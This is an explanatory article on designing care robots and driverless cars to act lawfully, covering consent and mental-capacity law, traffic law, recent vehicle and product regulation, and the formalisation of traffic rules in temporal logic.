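# Can health robots and driverless cars be built to act in line with the values of the law?

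## What does it mean to build a machine that acts on the law's values?

Health robots and driverless cars do things that the law regulates when people do them. A health robot is a machine that acts with some autonomy in care or treatment, such as a robot that helps a person dress or software that renews prescriptions. A driverless car does all the driving, at least within set conditions. A nurse who overrides a patient's refusal may break the law, and so may a driver who runs a red light. When a machine takes over either task, how the task is done still matters legally, but no person performs the act the law was written to regulate. Designers have to make the machine's conduct lawful, which is harder than it sounds, even in everyday situations.

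A care robot might find an older person with mild cognitive impairment on the kitchen floor after a fall, offer to call for help, and be told no. The law's protection of life and bodily integrity favours calling, but its protection of self-determination, which includes the freedom to refuse help that others think wise, counts against it. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) gives a rule for this case, written for a prototype home-assistance robot called ALMI. The robot must call emergency support within four minutes of finding someone on the floor, unless the person does not assent, in which case it must not call during those four minutes. The rule uses assent as a proxy for autonomy, but read literally, the exception also covers an unconscious person, who cannot assent.

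Meng, Sandoval and colleagues (2026), in *From Companion to Guardian*, take the opposite approach to silence. When their robot dog detects a fall, it asks "Are you okay?" and waits 60 seconds for an answer, or 20 if its camera also shows the person lying down for some time. An "okay" ends the episode, and silence sets off the alarm. The team ran 105 automated trials and 25 staged physical trials, with one researcher performing all the physical ones, so it is unknown how well the dog would respond to a frightened person after a real fall. *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?* (2025) distinguishes the right to decide without interference from the situation of people who lack the capacity to decide soundly. Someone with a head injury who answers "okay" may lack that capacity, and neither robot's rule makes this distinction.

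Suppose a police officer waves a driverless car through a red light just after a collision at the junction. The car should go, even though "stop at red" is a very clear rule. The Luxembourg Police tell road users that officers' orders prevail over the normal traffic rules, and that ignoring one brings a €145 fine and the loss of two licence points. Dutch law also gives officers' orders priority. Traffic law protects safety and the flow of traffic. The light ordinarily serves both, but when a crash has disrupted the junction, the officer's signals serve them better. In *On the Problem of Making Autonomous Vehicles Conform to Traffic Law*, the legal scholar and computer scientist Henry Prakken (2017) cites a 2014 press account of Google's test car, which then registered pedestrians as moving, column-shaped blurs of pixels. Such a car would avoid hitting the officer but disobey the order.

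### Rules, standards and the values behind them

A legal norm sets out what must, may or must not be done under the law. Norms can be rules, which fix the required conduct in advance ("stop at red"), or standards, which leave it to judgement ("drive with care"). Legal values are what both kinds of norm exist to protect: life, bodily integrity, self-determination, privacy, equality and the flow of traffic.

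Engineers have reason to prefer rules, since a machine can check a colour or a distance far more easily than it can check whether a driver is taking care. Traffic law suits them fairly well because strangers have to coordinate at speed and, as Prakken points out, can do that only if the directions are concrete. But traffic law also relies on standards. Google once capped its test cars at 25 mph in 35 mph zones, for safety. California police stopped one that was doing 24 mph with a long queue behind it, under a provision against driving so slowly as to impede "the normal and reasonable movement of traffic". The car was well within the speed limit, but it had protected safety at the expense of traffic flow, which the law also values.

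Even a rule that contains no standard can leave cases open. In *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, the English legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart (1958) imagined a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly forbids a car, but it is less clear whether it forbids a bicycle, roller skates, a toy car or an aeroplane. Hart argued that general words have a core of settled meaning and a penumbra of debatable cases around it. Logical deduction cannot settle the debatable cases, because facts do not come already classified in legal terms. Someone has to decide whether the word covers the thing, and take responsibility for that decision. Hart calls this feature open texture in *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of his later book *The Concept of Law*. Laws have to refer to classes of people, acts and things, since they cannot direct each individual separately,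 and so they depend on a widely shared ability to recognise what belongs to a class. A wheeled care robot that follows its user into the park would test that ability, because it is unclear whether the robot is a vehicle.

The American jurist Lon Fuller, Hart's opponent in the debate that followed, thought the problem extended beyond borderline cases. His counterexample was a working wartime truck that local people want to mount in the park as a memorial. The truck is clearly a vehicle, but the purpose of the ban hardly applies to it. *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (Schauer, 2008) recounts Fuller's insistence that the wording of a rule could never determine a legal outcome by itself. If Hart is right, a designer can build a machine that applies rules mechanically in plain cases and needs something more only in borderline ones. But the machine needs some grasp of purpose in every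 case if Fuller is right, because nothing in a rule's wording marks the cases where following it gives the wrong result.

A rule's purpose is not a reliable guide either. In a version of the park example from COHUBICOL, a research project on computational law, a scooter rider reasons that the ban must be meant for things that endanger passers-by and that a scooter is harmless. The rider enters the park, and an officer who reads the sign differently fines the rider.

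A programmer cannot solve the problem by writing the purpose down as one more exception either. Prakken's earlier position paper, *On how AI & law can help autonomous systems obey the law*, uses the American case of Riggs v. Palmer, in which a grandson killed his grandfather and then claimed his inheritance. The statute entitled him to it, but the court refused on the ground that nobody should profit from his own wrongdoing. Suppose a program's inheritance rule now carries the exception "unless the heir would profit from his own wrongdoing". Somebody would still have to specify that inheriting from a man you have killed counts as profiting from wrongdoing, because the open texture is now in the exception instead of the rule.

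### Law on robots, by robots and in robots

In *Laws on Robots, Laws by Robots, Laws in Robots*, Leenes and Lucivero (2014) distinguish several things people mean by "regulating robots."

Law on robots is ordinary law that applies to the people who make and use the machines, such as product liability. Andrea Bertolini argued in Robohub's *RoboLaw* (2014) that existing law covers any new robot from the moment it exists, in most cases as a product. Law by robots regulates people's behaviour through the design of the machine, an approach Van den Berg (2011) discusses in *Techno-elicitation*. A driverless car that will not move until its passenger has fastened the seat belt would be a simple case. Law in robots concerns the conduct of the machine itself, so the question of whether health robots and driverless cars can act in line with the law's values belongs here. Leenes and Lucivero mention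 street-cleaning robots and automated cars that have to observe traffic regulations. They also mention hospital robots that should not interrupt a mourning family, though that is a social norm more than a legal one.

A robot has no legal capacity to act, so strictly speaking legal norms cannot be addressed to it. Leenes, Palmerini and colleagues (2017), in *Regulatory challenges of robotics*, therefore hold that regulation targets the people who design, build or work with robots, and reaches the robots only through their design. Prakken accepts that a human may remain liable for everything the machine does, but observes that the design problem still has to be solved. The liable human still needs a machine whose behaviour keeps that human within the law.

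### Three ways to build it, and a change of task

Prakken distinguishes three designs. One, regimentation, rules out unlawful behaviour in advance, so the machine doesn't have to reason about the law. A speed cap is the crudest example, and Google's shows how a cap can satisfy a rule but violate a standard. In a more elaborate form, engineers check the machine's behaviour against a formal model of the norms before release. In the process Calinescu and colleagues propose, failure at any stage can halt deployment.

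The reasoning approach gives the machine a representation of the law and lets it work out what is lawful as it acts. *Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning* (2026) describes a current version. It uses a world model, software that predicts how the surroundings will change after an action, to supply context for the facts of the case. Symbolic legal rules turn those facts into constraints on what the robot may do.

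In the training approach, the machine learns lawful behaviour from examples or rewards. Google's self-driving project described a similar approach in March 2016, which was to give the car basic abilities to detect other road users and unfamiliar objects, and then "lots of practice in a wide range of situations".

Each design has a drawback. Regimentation can guarantee compliance, but only in situations that somebody foresaw, and others will arise in a kitchen or on a city street. Training copes better with variety but cannot guarantee compliance, so engineers have to test the result empirically. Reasoning needs the law in a form that a machine can process, and it faces the whole problem of open texture. Prakken argues that all three designs need a formal statement of the law, because engineers cannot otherwise check a design against the law or update it when the law changes. Real machines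 also combine the designs. Meng and colleagues' robot dog uses trained models to see and hear, and fixed rules to decide when to raise the alarm.

Researchers in AI and law have spent decades on software that helps officials and lawyers apply legal rules. Prakken's comparison explains why moving that software into a robot is not enough. When a program assesses a welfare claim, an official first puts the facts into legal terms, then makes the decision and can override the program's recommendation. A robot has to interpret the facts itself, such as identifying a police officer from pixels or a refusal from a mumble, and often must act before anyone could step in.

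Legal software mostly classifies past acts. When it considers future acts, as in drafting a contract, it usually deals with whole classes of them well in advance. A robot has to judge a single act that it is about to perform. But it doesn't have to weigh disputed evidence as a court does or answer an opposing party's arguments, and most of its cases will be mundane. Prakken also thinks it has less need to explain itself, since what matters is that it behaves lawfully, and a log file can be used if a case reaches court. Finally, legal software has a purely legal task, whereas a driverless car's purpose is to get from A to B. Its makers have to balance the law against convention, common sense and the passenger's goals, which is why Prakken calls the behaviour of such machines "rule-guided" rather than "rule-governed".

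Most of this list fits the car better than the care robot. A refusal on the kitchen floor is not a mundane case, and the interests at stake conflict as sharply as they might in court, although nobody is litigating. The point about explanation is open to dispute for both machines. Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, suggest that AI systems should have to give legally valid justifications for their decisions, as people expect of human decision-makers. They think this would be most useful where direct human oversight is no longer practical, which Prakken takes to be the normal condition for autonomous machines. The robot dog's log of what its sensors registered would show a court what happened, but would not by itself show that the machine had a lawful ground for acting.

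### Which norms, and how to make a machine follow them

Alignment means designing AI systems that act in line with human interests and values. Kolt and colleagues divide it into the normative problem of specifying how a system should act and the technical problem of making sure it acts that way.

The car and the care robot face different problems. At the red light, the rule is settled, since the officer outranks the signal, but the car has to recognise an officer and read a gesture. A better-drafted traffic code will not help if the car takes the officer for an obstacle. On the kitchen floor, the robot may hear the "no" perfectly well, but a better microphone will not settle whether a confused "no" should count or whether silence should count as a refusal.

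Legal alignment, the field that Kolt and colleagues survey, means designing AI systems to operate in accordance with legal rules, principles and methods. This is distinct from regulating the people who build them. Legal alignment looks to the law for answers to the normative problem. In one version, the system acts "as if" it were subject to the rules that would bind a human in its place, whether or not they bind the machine, so the approach does not depend on the robot having legal capacity.

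Somebody still has to decide whose law governs a car that crosses a border and which areas of law the machine should follow. They also have to decide whether to read a norm by its wording or its purpose, as in the dispute over the park, and whether probable compliance is enough or a formal guarantee is needed. Kolt and colleagues present legal alignment as a "lower bound", a minimum that other approaches to safe and ethical AI can build on, so a machine could meet it in full and still treat the person on the floor less well than it should.

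A machine conforms to a legal norm when it behaves as the norm requires, whatever produces the behaviour. It internalises the norm only if it treats the norm as a reason for acting.

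## What does the law ask of a driverless car and of a health robot?

Most traffic law requires only that drivers conform to its rules. A driver who stops at a red light has done what the law requires, whether from conviction or from fear of a fine. Prakken searched Dutch traffic legislation for provisions on how to drive and found only one that refers to the driver's state of mind, Article 6 of the Road Traffic Act 1994 (Wegenverkeerswet, or WVW). It concerns accidents in which a driver's fault kills or seriously injures someone. It mainly allows heavier penalties for drivers who have broken some other rule, so it adds no instructions on how to drive.

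### Dutch traffic law as driving instructions

Most of the instructions are in a lower regulation, the Traffic Rules and Signs Regulations 1990 (RVV), and they are concrete. Drivers must keep to the right, give way at junctions to traffic from the right, and be able to stop within the distance they can see to be clear. They must not cut across a military column or a motorised funeral procession. General criminal law consists of prohibitions, but these rules mostly prescribe what to do. They state exceptions as permissions, such as the one that lets cyclists ride in pairs. Traffic law is small compared with tax or social security law, and it changes less often.

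Prakken still found vague terms in the traffic rules. Drivers have to keep right "as much as possible", which cannot mean driving against the kerb, so a car must judge what is reasonable in the traffic around it. Drivers must also stop at a yellow light unless they are already too close to stop reasonably. Other rules are hard for a machine to apply even though people find them clear. Article 49, for example, requires drivers to give way to people who move with difficulty. Most drivers recognise such a person on sight, but a car has to infer the difficulty from how the person walks.

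The broadest norm is Article 5 WVW, which forbids anyone to endanger others on the road or impede traffic, or to risk doing either. Prakken reads it as covering dangerous driving that no specific rule covers, and also as an unwritten exception to every specific rule, because the WVW is a statute and outranks the RVV. A car may have to leave the right-hand lane or wait at a green light because keeping right or driving on would endanger someone. Prakken counts only three genuinely open norms in Dutch traffic law (Articles 5, 6 and 185 WVW), but Article 5 qualifies all the precise rules.

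Californian police stopped a Google car for driving at 24 mph in a 35 mph zone. Prakken thinks it would have broken Article 5 in the Netherlands. The speed limit would have been no excuse, because a limit forbids driving faster but does not permit every lower speed. The Californian provision makes an exception for a reduced speed that is "necessary for safe operation", and Google had capped the car's speed for safety. But the wording leaves open whether "necessary" depends on the road or on the particular car. A human driver could have safely gone faster on that road, but perhaps that car could not. The police evidently judged by the road. The problem did not end with Google's cap. GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a site that tracks vehicle regulation, lists draft UN guidance from May 2026 on "unreasonable disruption of traffic".

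Article 185 WVW concerns compensation, but Prakken also draws driving instructions from it. If a motor vehicle is involved in an accident with a pedestrian or cyclist, its owner is liable for their losses unless the owner can prove force majeure, roughly an event the driver could not fairly be expected to allow for. The victim does not have to show negligence or a broken traffic rule. Dutch courts seldom accept force majeure. A technical defect does not count, and unusual weather generally does not. A victim's mistake counts only if it was so improbable that the driver could reasonably ignore the possibility. The courts do not regard crossing suddenly, failing to give way or cycling without lights as improbable. If the victim is under 14, the mistake counts only if the child was reckless to a degree bordering on intent. As an example, commentators suggest older children who make a game of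 running across the road just in front of cars.

Prakken takes this as an instruction to do everything reasonable to avoid collisions and to expect other people's mistakes. Drivers must take more care near obstacles, pedestrian crossings, cycle paths and bus stops. Force majeure almost never succeeds as a defence if the driver saw the other person or should have. A car that followed the instruction would slow down beside a van parked near a school, because a child might run out, although no RVV rule sets a speed for that situation. But it could not slow down everywhere, or it would have the same problem as the Google car.

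Article 5 forbids dangerous driving, whereas Article 185 only makes accidents expensive. Prakken assumes that rational drivers will want to avoid paying damages, which seems fair for someone who owns one car. But a company with ten thousand cars could treat compensation as a running cost and stop adding precautions once they cost more than they saved, while still paying everything it owed under Article 185. That article rests on the principle that people who bring dangerous machines onto the road should protect those who are more vulnerable, so a designer who cares about the principle would have to add precautions even after they stopped saving the company money.

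### Law written for cars without drivers

Dutch legislators wrote the traffic rules with human drivers in mind. Several jurisdictions have since made laws for driverless cars, and some impose a stricter duty to obey traffic law than others.

Germany's version is the strictest. Since July 2021, section 1e of its Road Traffic Act has required that an autonomous vehicle be able to comply with the traffic rules by itself. The same section also covers accidents in which some harm is unavoidable. If the car could continue only by breaking traffic law, it must stop safely and propose manoeuvres to a human supervisor, who decides whether to approve one. For example, if a delivery van blocks the lane beside a solid white line, many human drivers would look and cross the line, but the autonomous car must stop until the supervisor approves a manoeuvre.

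Under EU law, an authority must certify a type of vehicle before manufacturers may sell it, a process called type-approval. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), in force in a version consolidated on 24 March 2026, covers fully automated vehicles in predefined areas, on fixed routes between hubs, and in automated valet parking. The manufacturer must document how it verified the system's performance, including "the respect of traffic rules". Member states may still regulate how these vehicles circulate in traffic, so an EU-approved car may have to drive differently in different member states.

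The UN rules are newer. The UN Economic Commission for Europe announced their adoption on 24 June 2026, according to ERTICO's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* explains that countries adopted identical rules under two treaties. Parties to the first, a 1958 agreement, will recognise one another's approvals. The United States, Canada and China voted for the rules under the second, a 1998 agreement that does not provide for mutual recognition. The version under the 1958 agreement is UN Regulation 185 (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). A new UN regulation like this takes effect after six months unless enough parties object (European Commission, 2025), and UN officials expect this one to take effect in January 2027. As of early December 2026, it is not yet in force.

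The draft that countries voted on requires an automated driving system to avoid collisions with safety-relevant objects and comply with traffic laws, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems Current State of Play* (2026). Manufacturers must demonstrate compliance through simulation, track tests and real-world trials, UN News (2026) reports. The rules rely on a "safety case", a structured argument from evidence that the vehicle is safe enough to sell, as Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains. They set no single numerical pass mark.

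The UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* treats lawfulness as a matter of probability. A car passes the self-driving test if it can travel autonomously "safely and legally", and it travels legally if it has "an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction", so a car that will occasionally break a rule can pass. Once the car is authorised, however, a single infraction gives the Secretary of State grounds to suspend or withdraw the authorisation. The Act does not specify how low a risk is acceptable or which infractions matter most. Unlike German law, it does not require the car to stop and ask when the only way forward is unlawful.

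Little of this applies yet. None of Part 1 of the Act, which contains the self-driving test, was in force in the text current to 12 June 2026. The Secretary of State cannot authorise any car until a statement of safety principles has taken effect. The government published a draft in June, and the consultation closed on 9 September, according to Mondaq's *UK Government Consults On Safety Principles For Automated Vehicles*. In October the trade body techUK wrote in *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government* (2026) that officials would analyse the responses and Parliament would still have to approve the final text. The Department for Transport's *Statement of Safety Principles Call for Evidence* gave the second half of 2027 as the target for the remaining regulations. A separate permit scheme for driverless passenger services is further ahead. The government laid the scheme's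 regulations before Parliament on 23 April 2026, according to the Department for Transport's *Automated passenger services permitting scheme* (2026).

### The careful and competent driver

Both the UK Act and the UN regulation compare the car with a careful and competent human driver. British courts already judge human drivers by this standard. Under the Road Traffic Act 1988, a person drives carelessly if their driving falls below what would be expected of a competent and careful driver, even if they are a learner doing their best. The standard concerns the driving and not the driver's intentions, so it can be applied to a machine without deciding whether the machine has intentions.

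This standard is higher than that of the average driver, since the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. But it's hard to say what it requires. The Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles* (2026), the June consultation, reports that an earlier call for evidence produced no clear definition, and that members of the public found the phrase somewhat ambiguous. The department rejected a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. Too few driverless cars will be on British roads in the next few years to produce statistically significant results, and collision figures arrive too late to help decide whether to authorise a car.

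The draft instead sets out ten principles for how a driverless car should behave. The car should follow traffic law and the Highway Code, respond to hazards before they develop, drive predictably, and take particular care around the people most at risk in a collision. It should also avoid disproportionately increasing the risk to any group of road users, which makes equality a concern of driving law. Following the whole Highway Code goes beyond legal duty, because much of the Code is advice. A human driver does not commit an offence merely by ignoring that advice, although a court may take the failure to follow it into account.

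The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, is considering a test for automated lane-keeping systems that defines a careful and competent driver as one good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners. The UN's drafters have left the definition largely to industry. Under the draft guidance summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, manufacturers explain how they determine and apply the concept, and no single method has priority. This is probably unavoidable for a regulation meant to work in dozens of countries, but it means that the companies whose cars must meet the standard will do much to define it.

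China has taken the opposite approach, at least for traffic rules. A Chinese testing method that GlobalAutoRegs summarises divides driving into 12 core tasks and checks them against 398 criteria, holding the car to the same rules as human drivers. Such a list can show that a car follows rules of the RVV type, such as those on stopping distances and priority at junctions. It is less useful for Article 5, because specific rules become dangerous in situations that nobody thought to list.

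New rules can also make a hard legal demand easier for a machine to meet. The British draft requires cars to detect and respond safely to instructions from the emergency services and other authorised officials, such as a wave from a police officer at a junction. Draft UN guidance, described in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation*, would let the manufacturer rely on remote intervention or on letting the officer drive the car. The car would still have to notice that somebody was giving it an instruction, but a human could work out what the instruction was.

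### Consent, refusal and capacity

Health robots enter an area of law made for doctors, nurses and care providers. In England, touching someone without their consent is a battery if they are an adult with capacity, even if the motive is kind. In 2002 the High Court heard the case of Ms B, who was paralysed from the neck down and wanted doctors to switch off her ventilator. The court found that she had the capacity to refuse treatment and that the hospital had been treating her unlawfully, although she would die without the ventilator. The stakes are much lower when a robot guides someone's arm into a sleeve, but the same principle applies, and the person may withdraw consent partway through dressing.

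Consent also requires some understanding. In Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board (2015), the UK Supreme Court held that doctors must take reasonable care to make patients aware of a treatment's material risks and of any reasonable alternatives. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would consider it significant, or if the doctor should realise that this particular patient would. A violinist and a retired swimmer might need to hear about different side effects of the same drug, so software that gives everyone the same leaflet could leave the violinist unaware of a material risk.

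The Mental Capacity Act 2005 applies in England and Wales when it is doubtful whether a person can make a decision. It opens with five principles. Carers must assume that a person has capacity unless it is shown otherwise. They may not treat someone as unable to decide unless all practicable steps to help that person decide have failed. An unwise decision does not by itself show a lack of capacity. Anything carers do for a person who lacks capacity must be in that person's best interests. Before acting, they must consider whether they could achieve the purpose as effectively in a way that restricts the person's rights and freedom less.

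Capacity relates to a particular decision at a particular time. Someone might be able to choose a shirt at nine o'clock but be unable to decide about surgery at ten. People lack capacity if, because of an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain, they cannot understand, retain or weigh the relevant information, or cannot communicate a decision by any means. No one may conclude that a person lacks capacity merely from age or appearance, or from a condition or behaviour that invites unjustified assumptions. A rule that made a robot disregard refusals from anyone with a dementia diagnosis would be easy to program but would contradict the Act.

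Read literally, the rule for the home robot ALMI treats silence from the person on the kitchen floor as a refusal. But under the Act, an unconscious person lacks capacity because they cannot communicate a decision. The decision must then be made in the person's best interests, which would nearly always favour calling for help. The robot dog that accepts "okay" as an answer starts from the right presumption, that the person has capacity, but a human carer who heard nonsense between the okays would have reason to doubt it.

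The legal position also depends on what the robot does. Lifting a person who has capacity and refuses would be a battery. Telephoning an ambulance involves no touching, so any legal objection would have to rest on privacy and confidentiality, where the law allows more exceptions. A designer could reasonably let a robot call an ambulance on weaker evidence than it would need to take hold of someone.

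The carer's state of mind also matters. Section 5 of the Act protects people who provide care without valid consent if they took reasonable steps to establish whether the patient had capacity, and reasonably believed both that the patient lacked it and that the care was in the patient's best interests. Parliament had human carers in mind, so it is unclear whose belief would count if a robot acted alone. The care provider might point to a belief it formed when it set up the robot, but that belief would be about the patient in general, and the Act requires one about the particular decision at the time it is made.

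### Confidentiality, dignity and equal treatment

A care robot picks up a lot of information that its user might tell a nurse but not a neighbour. English law requires those who receive such information to keep it confidential unless the user consents, the law requires disclosure or, in some cases, there is a strong public interest in disclosing it. A robot that announces a missed HIV tablet in front of a visiting nephew discloses confidential medical information, even if the announcement was meant as a reminder.

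Data protection law adds further conditions. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) forbids processing health data unless a listed ground applies, such as explicit consent or the provision of care under a duty of professional secrecy. Another ground allows processing to protect someone's vital interests, but only if the person is physically or legally incapable of consenting, so it does not cover a robot reporting on a lucid person who has said no. Article 22 restricts decisions that software makes alone and that significantly affect someone, which could include refusing to renew a prescription.

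Consent to data processing is separate from consent to treatment, and a robot may have one without the other. *Normative-Aware Ontology for Assistive Robotics*, by Borboni, Pedrazzi and Zanoletti, describes a system for home rehabilitation after a stroke, modelled on Italian and EU law. In one example, a caregiver is ready to run an exercise session that requires video. The clinical protocol allows the session, but the system blocks it because the patient has not consented to video for that purpose, even though the patient may be willing to do the exercises. The design was tested only on illustrative scenarios.

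Dignity is the least precise of these norms. Article 1 of the Charter of Fundamental Rights of the European Union declares human dignity inviolable. Article 3, also under the heading of dignity, protects physical and mental integrity and requires free and informed consent in medicine. The Charter binds EU institutions, and member states when they implement EU law, so it applies to a robot mostly through other legislation. In England, Regulation 10 of the Health and Social Care Act 2008 (Regulated Activities) Regulations 2014 requires care providers to treat people with dignity and respect. This includes ensuring their privacy, supporting their autonomy, independence and involvement in the community, and having due regard to characteristics such as age, disability, race and religion.

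*From Pluralistic Normative Principles to Autonomous-Agent Rules* (Townsend, Paterson and colleagues, 2022) uses this regulation in its work on a robot that helps people dress. Its example of the legal side of dignity is that the robot should keep sensitive personal information confidential unless the user permits disclosure. It treats letting users do things for themselves, such as making their own tea, as a matter of ethics, but the regulation's reference to independence suggests that this is a legal matter too. A robot that dresses a man in four minutes may serve him worse than one that waits twelve minutes while he does up his own buttons, and a manufacturer that measures only speed and safety would miss that difference.

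The requirement of equal treatment applies to how a health robot perceives its users. Under Britain's Equality Act 2010, a service provider can discriminate unintentionally. If a practice puts people who share a protected characteristic at a particular disadvantage, the provider must show that the practice is a proportionate way of achieving a legitimate aim. Providers must also make reasonable adjustments for disabled people. Speech recognition that works well for most users but mishears people with slurred speech after a stroke would be a problem under both rules. In a care robot, it would also undermine consent, because the robot would miss refusals from the people it misheard.

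### What product law requires of a health robot

The norms on consent and dignity mostly bind people who provide care. The robot's manufacturer is subject to product law, which in the EU has three main parts that apply from different dates.

The Medical Device Regulation has applied since 26 May 2021, though some older devices have until the end of 2027 or 2028 to comply. It covers products that their manufacturer intends for medical purposes such as diagnosis, monitoring or treatment, so a robot sold to help a stroke patient exercise probably falls under it, and a robot sold purely for companionship may not. Manufacturers must reduce risks as far as possible without worsening the balance of benefit and risk. They must remove hazards through design where they can, then add protective measures, and rely on warnings only for the risks that remain. In the scheme that Borboni and colleagues describe,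 a balance exercise with a home-use device stays blocked until there is evidence of risk controls such as a caregiver's presence and a briefing on preventing falls.

The new Machinery Regulation replaces an older directive on 20 January 2027, so in December 2026 the directive still applies. Under the regulation, machines that learn and act with some autonomy must stay within their defined task and space of movement, and it must be possible to correct them at all times to keep them safe. Manufacturers must also consider the psychological stress that working close to a machine can cause, which may matter as much as the risk of a bruise to a frail person with a robot arm at her shoulder.

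Since 2 February 2025, the Artificial Intelligence Act has prohibited AI systems that exploit a person's age or disability to distort their behaviour in a way likely to cause significant harm. A companion robot that played on a confused user's loneliness to keep her from seeing a doctor could fall under this ban. As enacted in 2024, the Act also treats AI as high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, that needs assessment by an outside body. Manufacturers of such systems have to manage risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, examine their data for bias, keep logs, and design the system so that people can oversee and interrupt it. These duties do not yet bind manufacturers of medical robots. They were due to apply to medical devices from 2 August 2027, but the Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone them to August 2028 at the latest, and ERTICO has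 since listed the amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, as having entered into force.

The law that approves a driverless car for sale requires the manufacturer to show that the car follows the rules of the road. None of the three product laws requires a manufacturer to show that a health robot follows the law of consent. Each provides in some way for stopping a dangerous machine, but the closest any of them comes to requiring a robot to stop when the patient says no is the AI Act's reference to fundamental rights. A robot could therefore pass its safety assessment even if no care provider could lawfully use it on a reluctant patient.

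### Whether the car is the easier case

Prakken concludes that traffic law is "rather precise and uncontroversial" and that all that counts is whether the car behaves correctly. He leaves open whether the same approach would suit other machines. It would not suit a care robot, because putting a person's arm into a sleeve can be care or battery, depending on what the person understands and wants. Even a perfect record of the robot's movements would not show which it was.

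Better drafting would not remove this difference between traffic law and the law on mental capacity. A traffic authority can replace "drive at a safe speed" with "30 mph" and lose fairly little, because strangers on a road benefit from all following the same limit. If a health ministry replaced the test of capacity with a memory score, it would stop some people from making decisions they are able to make. The Mental Capacity Act is vague partly because Parliament wanted carers to consider each person individually.

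The legal requirements for cars are therefore easier to state and to check afterwards than those for health robots, but not necessarily easier to meet. Article 185 doesn't mention what a cyclist is thinking, but a car that has to anticipate mistakes must estimate whether the cyclist has seen it and whether a child beside a parked van is about to run. It has perhaps a second to do this and cannot ask them. If it stops as a precaution, it may be impeding traffic, which is also unlawful.

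A care robot usually has more time than a driverless car. It can ask again in simpler words, find the person's hearing aid, or call a human. The Mental Capacity Act requires carers to try that sort of help before they treat anyone as unable to decide. The robot can also stop most dressing or feeding tasks without doing much harm. In an emergency, choosing to wait can do serious harm, which is why the fall in the kitchen is a hard case.

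The difficulty also varies within each field. Some care law is as easy to check as a speed limit. In England, for example, an advance decision to refuse life-sustaining treatment must be in writing, signed and witnessed. A robot could verify those formalities more easily than a car could decide how slowly to pass a school. In ordinary driving, the law is probably easier for a car to follow than care law is for a health robot. When a child is near the kerb, the car's legal task is about as open-ended as a carer's, and the car has far less time to act.

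## How is traffic law turned into instructions that a car can check?

Section 4(1) of the German Road Traffic Regulations (StVO) requires the distance to the vehicle ahead to "generally be large enough" for a driver to stop safely even if that vehicle brakes suddenly. The English wording comes from *SanDRA* (2025), which describes a system that checks a language model's driving decisions against formal traffic rules. A learner driver can follow this rule after a few lessons, but a program that checks a car's compliance many times a second needs a distance in metres, which section 4(1) does not give.

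There are two explanations for the missing number. Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues, in *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic* (2020), say that exact figures would be of little use to courts, which have to decide cases in which nobody measured anything. A driverless car records its surroundings, so exact rules make sense for it. McLachlan, Neil and colleagues, in *Smart Automotive Technology Adherence to the Law* (2021), think rules for drivers are vague so that they can cover unforeseen circumstances and balance competing values. Rules for manufacturers, such as those on brake design, are exact and fairly easy to formalise. A driverless car's manufacturer has to satisfy both sets of rules.

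The law's vagueness about following distances seems to be mainly about evidence, so engineers can probably replace it with numbers and lose little. Each number put on a duty such as driving with due care probably gives up some of the law's ability to adapt, because the vagueness there seems to have a purpose.

### From statute to formula

Maierhofer and colleagues turn law into formulas in four steps, the first of which is to collect the sources of a rule. For German motorways, they used the StVO (Germany's road traffic regulations), the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic (a treaty on which many countries base their traffic law), court decisions, a legal commentary and lawyers' advice.

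Next they rewrite the rule in precise ordinary language, so that lawyers can check it before they translate it into logic. The distance rule now requires the car to keep a large enough gap to avoid hitting any vehicle ahead in its lane, even if one or more of them suddenly stop. If another driver cuts in and takes up the gap, the car has a fixed time to restore it. Section 4(1) also restricts braking without good reason, which becomes a second rule.

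The third step is to define predicates, which are statements that are true or false of a traffic situation, such as "in the same lane". Most are defined by geometry. Two vehicles are in the same lane if the sets of lanes they occupy overlap. A vehicle is cutting in if it occupies more than one lane, including the driverless car's, and is angled towards the driverless car's lane.

The team assigns numbers to the law's vague words. Its program treats a car as part of a traffic jam if at least three vehicles ahead of it in its lane are doing 10 km/h or less. In a jam, a car may pass the traffic to its left at a "slightly higher speed", which the team sets at less than 20 km/h faster. A car with no slow vehicle in front impedes traffic if it drives 54 km/h or more below the speed that the limit, the type of vehicle and the view ahead allow. The team lists these figures as user-defined parameters,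 so another engineer could choose different ones and still claim to have formalised the same law.

The last step combines the predicates into a formula. Maierhofer and colleagues use temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what must hold always, eventually or within a set time. Their version, metric temporal logic, can also express durations. In a slightly simplified form, the distance rule looks like this:

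G ( same lane ∧ in front ∧ ¬O[0, 3 s] (cut-in begins) ⇒ keeps safe distance )

In the formula, G means "always", O means "at least once in the past" (here, within the last three seconds), and ¬ means "not". The car must always keep a safe distance from any vehicle ahead in the same lane, unless that vehicle started cutting in during the last three seconds. Without this exception, any driver who cut in would put the car in breach of the law.

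A monitor can check a recorded journey against the formula, and a planner can check a possible path before the car takes it. Maierhofer and colleagues checked more than 2,500 recorded vehicles, most of them from a dataset of ordinary traffic on German motorways. Each recording lasted only several seconds. About 63% of the vehicles kept the safe distance, 78% obeyed the speed rule, and 37% obeyed all the rules tested. So many vehicles probably failed partly because drivers do break the law and partly because the formulas are stricter than the law as police and courts apply it.

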